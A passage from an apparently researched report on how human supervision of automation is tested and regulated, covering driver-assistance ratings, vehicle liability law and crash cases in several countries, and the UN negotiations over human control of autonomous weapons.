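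Testers follow a script, so they can repeat the procedure on any car, and manufacturers know what to improve. But these tests assess safeguards, and nobody has shown that drivers of better-rated cars miss fewer hazards. A tester who looks away for a long time will learn whether the car eventually gives a warning, but would not find the weakness seen in San Antonio, where brief glances at the road kept restarting the timer.

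Euro NCAP has graded assisted driving since 2020. It scores how much the car helps with driving and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and uses only the lower one. It adds this to a score for safety backup, meaning what the car does in an emergency or when the driver stops responding. In the first round, Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for backup. It received 36 + 95 = 131 points out of 200, and a grade of "moderate".

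Using the lower score is a good idea, because steering very well does not make up for a driver who has stopped watching. The backup score can still make up for low engagement, which is reasonable as long as the backup works without the driver. But Euro NCAP judges engagement from features such as the system's name, its displays, its monitoring and its response to the driver's steering. Like IIHS, it does not measure whether ordinary owners catch the car's errors after months of use.

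NHTSA plans to study contextual driver monitoring systems with members of the public. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes the proposal, which the agency published for comment in June 2026. A contextual monitor would track the direction of the driver's head and eyes, as well as heart rate, how the driver is handling the car, and whether the driver has looked at hazards on the road. It could then adapt its warnings to the danger.

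NHTSA intends to recruit 48 drivers, who will each make four ten-minute drives in a simulator with one of two kinds of monitor. They will occasionally read out numbers from a tablet as a distraction. Each of the first three drives will include a safety-relevant event, and in the fourth the driver will have to brake or otherwise act to avoid a collision. The drivers will then fill out questionnaires about how useful, annoying and accurate the monitoring seemed.

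This is a reasonable way to improve a prototype and find out whether people would tolerate it, but it cannot show that they would remain attentive. Even if all 48 drivers avoided the collision, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%, or about 12% for each monitor if half the drivers used each one. After three eventful drives, the drivers will also have learned to expect something in the fourth.

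| Test | Who is tested | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS safeguard ratings | The car, with trained testers | Whether warnings and lock-outs work as intended | Whether owners respond by paying attention |
| Euro NCAP grading | The car, with trained testers | Whether its help outruns its efforts to keep the driver engaged | Whether owners catch its errors |
| NHTSA's planned study | 48 members of the public | Whether people accept contextual monitoring, and large differences in response | Rare misses; behaviour after long use |

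A regulator could fill much of this gap by adding a test in which a few hundred experienced owners each face one surprise failure of the automation. To check for rarer misses by drivers, it would need cars that record every time the driver braked or swerved for something the automation had ignored, along with the crashes in which the driver did neither.

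## Vehicle law: who is in charge and who answers for a crash

Until regulators have tests like these, they must write rules without knowing how often ordinary owners miss their cars' errors. They must choose which kinds of automation to permit. Washington, D.C., for example, allows companies to test self-driving cars only with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026). Regulators can require a design, such as a brake pedal, or a result, such as stopping within a set distance. They can make either the person in the car or the company behind it responsible for how it drives. They can also control what the company calls its product.

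*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* separates direct control, in which a person can overrule the machine, from indirect control, in which people rely on evidence that the machine performs well. Requiring a brake pedal preserves direct control, but the pedal helps only if somebody is ready to press it.

For supervised driving (Level 2), most legal systems treat the person behind the wheel as the driver and hold that person responsible for a crash. They differ more about cars that drive themselves.

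### The United Kingdom

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* largely follows proposals from the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Every authorised car must have a company responsible for how it drives, as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

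*Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Act, calls a person in such a car the "user-in-charge" when the self-driving feature is on and they are in a position to control the car but are not controlling it. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. For other purposes they are still the driver, so they need a licence, must be sober, and can be guilty of leaving the car parked illegally.

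When the car needs the person to drive, it issues a "transition demand", and the immunity ends when the period for responding runs out. Suppose the car allows ten seconds:

- If it crosses a solid line after eight seconds, the user is still immune.
- If it hits a barrier after 12 seconds because nobody has taken over, prosecutors can charge the user, unless the car failed to deal with the missed demand as its authorisation required.
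- If the user takes over after six seconds and crashes because of something the car did earlier, the user keeps the immunity unless their own driving was also at fault.

This fits the evidence on takeovers better than a duty to supervise, because nobody has to notice the car's mistakes. The difficulty is that after a takeover, the user is judged by what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Drivers in Merat's study needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A court should therefore count having just looked up from a film as one of the circumstances. If it compared the user with a driver who had been watching the road all along, it would punish people for failing to do something that most of them cannot do.

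Users who claim the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for responding had not run out. The proof will usually be in the car's data, so the immunity is of little use to users who cannot get those data.

The Act also makes it an offence to use a car on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight, which can lead to two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone. Users lose their immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself outside its authorised limits.

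Insurers pay crash victims first and then recover the money from whoever is liable, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self driving cars* (2024) describes. Victims therefore don't have to wait for a court to decide whether the driver or the software was at fault.

The Act became law in May 2024, but the immunity has not yet taken effect, so courts have not interpreted it. In June 2025, the government said it would bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

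### Germany

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let people in Level 3 cars turn their attention away from the road. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive itself as intended.

The duty to act on obvious circumstances requires more of a person than the British rule does. Somebody answering email would probably notice a loud bang or a siren, but not faded lane markings. The duty is reasonable only if courts interpret "obvious" narrowly.

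The car's registered keeper owes compensation even if nobody was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers it. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. A victim can therefore recover money without proving who or what was in control. Parliament also doubled the maximum compensation for crashes that an automated system causes, to €10 million for deaths and injuries.

A second law, in 2021, allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch it continuously, and the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. A person can realistically do this job as long as the vehicle can wait for an answer. But a remote employee with time to think can still make a dangerous mistake, as the one who gave the wrong answer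 about the school bus in Austin did.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

UN Regulation 185 covers cars that do all the driving themselves, whether or not they may ask a person to take over. The UN's vehicle-rules forum approved the text on 24 June 2026. The regulation is not yet in force, though UN News expected it to take effect about a month after approval. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

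Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) show that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, its "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough), and monitoring of the cars in service. This is sensible because no fixed list of tests could cover everything that happens on a road. But regulators need enough expertise to find flaws in a manufacturer's argument. A weak review in one country would also affect others, because the countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals.

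The security company Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that the UN rules for automated driving systems distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" to take over on request from those that do not. A system that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user doesn't respond, the system must bring the car to a safe state by itself.

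Regulators are still debating how a handover should work. One set of proposals from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the car stop safely when there is too little time for a handover, and would suspend the user's other activities as soon as a handover starts. Both changes fit the evidence that people can take the wheel quickly but need longer to understand the traffic. The proposals would also require the user to be in a position to use the controls, rather than to touch the wheel. That would be a weaker requirement unless the car also checked the user's attention, because a person can be in the right position and still be asleep.

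### The United States

In the United States, the federal government sets standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and insurance and decide most questions of liability. Manufacturers certify their own cars and can sell them without federal approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

The standards of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) assume that a car has a driver. A company that wants to sell cars without a brake pedal needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for cars that no person will ever drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense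 Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Other proposals would remove requirements for windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear displays. The steering wheel requirement could be dropped next, according to Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026).

For braking only, the proposal would require a result instead of a particular design. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), stopping distance would be measured from the moment the computer sends the braking command. The test would therefore show how well the brakes work, but not whether the computer would notice a child in the road.

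NHTSA began work on standards for the driving itself in March 2026. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) notes that US law requires such standards to be objective and testable. This requirement will make it hard to copy the UN rules, which the United States voted for, because they depend so much on judging each manufacturer's safety case. NHTSA has also withdrawn its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate self-driving vehicles. It may therefore finish removing the controls before it has a standard for how well the cars must drive.

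Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* objects that passengers would have no standard way to stop the car. NHTSA replied that it expects manufacturers to provide a way to stop but would let each decide how it works. It also worries, reasonably, that passengers might misuse a brake pedal, since someone who has not been watching the road is a poor judge of when to brake. A button that signals the car to stop at the next safe place is different because the car still does the driving. Putting that button in the same place in every car would cost little and help people find it in an emergency.

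For now, the agency depends heavily on what it learns after crashes. Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 crashes of self-driving vehicles and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its follow-up had helped open seven investigations and had prompted seven recalls.

States are meanwhile writing their own rules, including some for driverless trucks (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). A California law signed in September 2026 will regulate where remote drivers work and what licences they hold. From July 2028, companies must also have technicians who can go to a stranded car (Legal 500, 2026, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*). This requirement addresses failures like the one during the San Francisco power cut.

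| Arrangement | What the law expects of a person | Whether people can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving, in most countries | Watch the road throughout and correct the car | Not reliably for long periods |
| British user-in-charge | Take over when the car asks | Usually, but they may drive badly at first |
| German Level 3 driver | Take over when the car asks or the need is obvious | Usually when asked; otherwise only if the signs are very plain |
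| German technical supervisor | Approve a manoeuvre or switch the vehicle off | Usually, if the vehicle can wait and the information is good |
| Fallback user under UN Regulation 185 | Take over when the car asks, after it checks that they are ready | Probably, if the check measures more than posture |
| Passenger in a US driverless car | Nothing | Yes |

### What a product may be called

A regulator can also try to correct what drivers believe about their cars. The British Act allows companies to use certain terms only for cars the government has authorised as self-driving, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains. A separate offence covers other marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself, so a company cannot avoid the restriction just by inventing a new term.

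California has accused Tesla of false advertising over the name "Full Self-Driving" and demanded that the company change it, according to SlashGear's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (2026). Tesla now adds "(Supervised)" to the name.

Names affect expectations. In 2019, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without mentioning the manufacturers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. But the survey measured first impressions, and owners learn more from months of driving than from a name. The name "BlueCruise" hardly suggests that a car can drive itself, yet the driver in San Antonio still relied on the system too much. Controlling names is easy and worthwhile, but it cannot replace rules about how the car behaves.

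### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb blame. The public and the courts blame the nearest human operator, who had limited control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, an airliner whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

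The idea is useful only if it can distinguish unfair from fair blame. The operator nearest to an accident may also have done something wrong. It helps to ask what the operator could realistically have done, who designed the job, and whether each party's share of the blame matches its share of control.

#### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

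The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber's driving system identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, the engineers had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, and they relied on the operator to act in the meantime. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking on, and the car avoided her in 17.

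Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber. The company had assessed the risks poorly, rarely checked what its operators were doing, and taken too little account of how automation makes people complacent. About five months before the crash, it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

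In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury charged its operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she could have put the phone away, and doing so might have saved Herzberg's life. But Uber had far more control over the risk. It had chosen the one-second delay, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and left one person to watch a dull road for hours. Elish's idea therefore still fits how the law divided the blame.

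#### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from slowing the car. He settled with Angulo and Benavides's family before their case against Tesla reached a jury in August 2025. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled drivers about Autopilot and let them use it on roads it was not designed for, while Tesla blamed McGee alone.

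The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, nearly twice the value of the harm.

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reports. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They want the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172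 million.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of manufacturers objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replied in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

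The manufacturers have a point, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, though not looking at the road, and so had more direct control than most supervising drivers do at the moment of a crash. But drivers do drop their phones, and a driver who believes the car will handle the driving is more likely to bend down for one. Tesla also knew from the Williston crash three years earlier that people used Autopilot on roads with cross traffic. It is fair to hold a company partly responsible for misuse it could foresee and reduce. Whether Tesla's share should be 33% is much harder to judge, because no formula converts a design decision into a percentage.

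The verdict shows that drivers do not always take all the blame. A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a company, while a criminal court usually has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. Civil liability is therefore often the better tool for regulators who want the law to reflect a company's share of control.

### Who should pay, and for what

The main argument for making companies pay for crashes is that they can improve the design of every car. Suppose better driver monitoring would cost $60 million to install and prevent ten crashes that each do $10 million of harm. It would be worth installing, since it would prevent $100 million of harm. A company that pays for all of that harm has a financial reason to install it, but one that pays for only a third would save about $33 million, which is less than the monitoring costs.

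Punitive damages can make up the difference, but they are unpredictable and slow. Tesla is still contesting the verdict more than seven years after the Key Largo crash. A rule that requires good monitoring would take effect sooner and cover every manufacturer.

The British approach would have changed little in either case, because its immunity applies only to cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves. Vasquez was testing an unfinished system and McGee was using a Level 2 one, so the law would have treated both as ordinary drivers. If a manufacturer can sell nearly the same technology as either Level 2 or Level 3, shifting liability only for cars that drive themselves could give it a reason to choose Level 2, because the driver then remains responsible. Regulators can weaken that incentive by also holding makers of Level 2 systems liable for foreseeable misuse.

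One objection to making somebody else pay for crashes is that drivers may take less care. This matters little while a car is properly driving itself, since the driver's care was not preventing crashes anyway. It matters more for supervised driving, but most drivers have insurance, so they would not pay most of the damages themselves. They also have other reasons to be careful, such as the risk of prison or death.

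The law can also separate compensating victims from punishing drivers. A company might have to pay for all the harm while the driver still loses their licence for using a phone. Penalties work best against what people choose to do, such as drinking, picking up a phone or hanging a weight on the steering wheel, and much less well against the gradual loss of attention, which nobody chooses. A fair law would therefore punish drivers for those choices and expect manufacturers to design for the loss of attention.

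Regulators could avoid the problem by banning partial automation, at least for supervised driving. A ban might do little harm to safety, since these systems have shown no clear benefit and automatic emergency braking could stay in place. But it would rule out future systems that might do better and take away a convenience that many drivers value and use without crashing.

A narrower restriction seems better supported. Regulators could allow supervised driving only on suitable roads and at speeds where the car can brake for a stopped vehicle by itself. They could also make the NTSB's recommendations on driver monitoring and emergency braking binding. On Interstate 10, such a rule would have required the car to travel more slowly or have better brakes, and the Honda driver's life would have depended less on the other driver's attention.

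## Weapons rules: what human judgement and control must consist of

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, and have argued mostly about wording. Their governments agree that people must keep some kind of judgement or control over these weapons, but not on what people would have to do or whether a treaty should require it. Vehicle regulators can often set a specific number, such as the ten seconds a Level 3 car must wait for its driver to take over.

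Nobody can check a rule such as "a human must control the weapon", because an army could claim to comply whether a commander studies the area for an hour or a soldier presses a button. A usable rule specifies who must exercise control, what that person must know and be able to do, at what point in the attack, and what evidence would show a failure. For example, it might require the commander to set the weapon's target type, area and running time before activating it, and to record why the expected harm to civilians is lawful. The weapon would have to stop when the time ran out. A missing record, or a weapon that kept operating after its time ran out, would be evidence of a breach.

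### Three formulas

| Formula | Who uses it | What it asks of people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners and many states | Enough understanding and influence to direct the weapon and answer for its effects | How much is enough |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The United States | A decision about using force that suits the weapon and the mission | What counts as appropriate, which the Pentagon decides |
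| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | UN drafts up to mid-2026 | A judgement that the attack is lawful, and measures to put that judgement into effect | Which measures a particular context needs |

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and legal reviews. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input at the time of use than a loitering munition over a city.

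The article interprets the formula to mean that people must still be able to understand the weapon, intervene and override it "when necessary". That is close to what other countries call control. But if the Pentagon decides when this ability is necessary, an outsider can hardly show that a weapon violates the rule.

American diplomats object that no fixed threshold could suit every weapon and mission, and this is true of numerical limits. A ship's gun may have to stay on for hours during an attack, while 20 minutes may be too long for a weapon searching a busy town. But a rule can prescribe a procedure instead of a number, for example by requiring every commander to set a time limit and justify it. The Lieber Institute article also warns that a rigid requirement of meaningful human control could keep operators in constant manual mode. Few supporters of meaningful human control ask for that,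 and on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, limits set in advance can be enough.

The directive may be about to change. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version exists. In April the Pentagon had already revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets. In the new text, quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

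Both statements could be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice. But soldiers could move from approving attacks to monitoring them, which people do less well, without any change to the words "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### The UN draft of December 2025

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts (GGE) to draw up elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a common draft. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the version of 18 December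 2025, divides human control into specific measures.

#### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The draft covers any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, so the definition seems to include Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that fires at whatever matches its settings. The definition leaves out software that proposes targets, such as Lavender.

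Some governments worried that the word "identify" would narrow the definition, since a state could claim that its weapon was excluded because a person did the identifying. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair added the clause about parameters to address this concern. Armies also disagree about the boundary. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the American definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what the term means.

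#### The ban on effects nobody can anticipate and limit

The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. The ban applies even if a commander can do one but not the other. For example, a commander may be able to confine a weapon to one valley without knowing what it will attack there, or may know that it mistakes ferries for warships but have no way to keep it out of the harbour.

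The draft's ban applies to a particular use of a weapon, so the same weapon may be lawful on the open sea and unlawful near a port. It also depends on the user, since one commander may understand a weapon that another does not. As Singapore's delegate pointed out in the later talks, the law does not demand perfect prediction. But the draft does not specify how accurate a prediction must be, which makes the ban hard to apply except in extreme cases.

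#### The measures

The draft then lists measures that states should take. Some depend on a person's engagement, while others constrain only the machine.

| Measure | Person or machine? |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses whether the attack is lawful | Person |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Both: the machine must obey the limits, and a person must choose suitable ones |
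| No significant change to the mission without human intervention, including through learning during the mission | Machine |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | Machine, plus a person if somebody has to send the order |
| A defined perimeter, and only military objects as targets | Mostly machine, though a person places the perimeter |
| Testing, including realistic simulations | Mostly machine |
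| Training, instructions and understandable displays | Person |
| Steps to prevent and reduce automation bias | Person |

The draft joins the options for deactivation with "and/or", so an army may choose a weapon that disables itself after 30 minutes and provide no stop command. Automatic deactivation needs nobody's attention, but it could leave nobody able to react if a bus arrives after five minutes. A stop command would allow a reaction only if somebody notices the problem and can still communicate with the weapon.

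The measure on automation bias is the vaguest. States should prevent and mitigate the bias "as much as possible", with no indication of how. The measure also applies only to autonomous weapons, although officers who approve long lists of proposed targets are probably more exposed to the bias.

The draft requires training but does not require anyone to test whether the trained people can predict what the weapon will do. It also does not require regular practice or limit how many weapons one person may oversee or for how long. The Patriot crews of 2003 had training, instructions and a chain of command, so an army could formally adopt most of the draft's measures and still leave its operators unable to perform their role.

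### The argument over word order

In the group's final week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates spent hours on this change in word order.

Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control while the weapon operates. Pakistan objected that if only the judgement is "human", readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. Britain, answering a similar concern from Portugal, said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Norway was very sceptical but willing to accept the change if the rest of the text preserved the human role. Human Rights Watch asked in its statement to the meeting (*Convention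 on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026) for "human" to apply to both "judgement" and "control".

Britain's point is correct but incomplete. Software that keeps a weapon inside a perimeter is a non-human control, but a person has to choose the perimeter. The word order makes little practical difference if the next sentence makes clear that people exercise the control, as it did in the chair's proposal.

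#### Judging once or staying able to act

The dispute about that next sentence was more important. Under the chair's proposal, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Suppose a commander correctly judges that no civilians are using a road and sends a weapon to search it for two hours. If refugees start to arrive after 40 minutes, the commander has, on one reading of the proposal, already done everything it requires.

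Ireland proposed adding that people must also keep the ability to act on their judgement. Norway and Pakistan supported this, and Norway pointed out that the law of war imposes a duty of constant care, which can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. With this addition, the commander would need a way to recall the weapon, or would have to set a running time too short for the traffic on the road to change.

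Singapore thought the demand for human control was impossible to meet in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that people need not control the weapon constantly, as long as they can apply a judgement when the law requires one. This seems a good answer. There is rarely anything new to judge during a ten-second interception, but that reasoning does not extend to a weapon that searches for two hours.

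Earlier that day the United States had suggested that people should put their judgements into effect through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before the attack. Pakistan welcomed the idea but thought it would fall short if it meant only that people must act with care. A commander can plan an attack very carefully and still lack the capacity to stop it. The same objection applies to "good faith human judgement and care", the phrase that the United States had proposed in March, according to the Lieber Institute article.

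The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a middle position. It told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This allows weapons that nobody can recall, as long as their limits keep the effects within what the commander foresaw.

### The report of September 2026

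The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report's central phrase is now "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer describes "control". Turkey's delegate referred to this wording throughout the text a few hours before the group adopted the report, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair used the same wording when he presented the report the following week, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, but he added that the report also specifies how people are to exercise both control and judgment.

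| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States shall refrain from making, acquiring or transferring them | Paragraph deleted |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References deleted |
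| Ethical considerations | Commanders should give them due regard | Reference deleted |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that people understand what it can and cannot do | People must be able to understand its use and likely effects |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States, which insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. It also lists the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These references came from a later draft (July 2026), which required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

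That deletion matters because a commander cannot anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. An explicit requirement would have given the people who review new weapons something definite to test, even if any duty to anticipate effects arguably already implies predictability.

The chair himself removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. On 3 September he explained, according to the United Nations transcript, that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. He also said that the wording on understanding the weapon changed because it is difficult to ensure that anyone understands something. That is true, but the new wording requires less of an army, because a clear manual makes a weapon understandable even if the commander never reads it.

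According to Human Rights Watch, the report also narrows the relevant law from all international law to the law of war. The chair's summary refers instead to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which Norway took to include human rights law where it applies in war. The narrowing may therefore be smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests.

The definition still depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. But it seems to leave out weapons that people send against a specific group of targets. The chair put on record that this means a group the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon sent to destroy one column of tanks that an officer has identified would presumably fall outside the definition, while one sent to find any tanks in the area would fall inside. This boundary is sensible because in the second case nobody has chosen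 which tanks the weapon will attack.

### What governments and campaigners want

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects them to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

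For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while they are using it, and may be full of civilians an hour later, whereas a warship remains a military object. The restriction therefore reduces how much a person has to watch for after releasing the weapon. They still have to watch, because a tank's crew can surrender and a weapon can mistake a civilian lorry for a launcher. The December draft contained a similar restriction, but it had disappeared by July.

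Human Rights Watch also wants to ban weapons that target people, and wants the rules to refer to human rights law. It still urged states to adopt the draft because it thought negotiators could strengthen it later. Austria said the result fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

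Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It agrees that human control helps to ensure that attacks are lawful, but wants the "specific forms and methods" left to each state. This makes the agreement nearly empty, because a government that defines control for itself can always meet its own definition. The United States, by contrast, has rejected the term "human control" but has a published policy that requires tests and reviews of its own weapons. It argues that existing law requires human judgement where it matters, and that new standards could hold back armies whose enemies ignore those standards.

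That last argument is a serious one, since a ban that only careful armies obey could put them at a disadvantage. It is a much stronger objection to a limit on intercepting missiles than to a duty to record who authorised an attack and with what limits, because keeping this record takes little time and gives an enemy no advantage.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposes using the report as a step towards a binding treaty. The states that accepted the text therefore disagree about whether it describes their existing duties or begins new law.

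### Two more years

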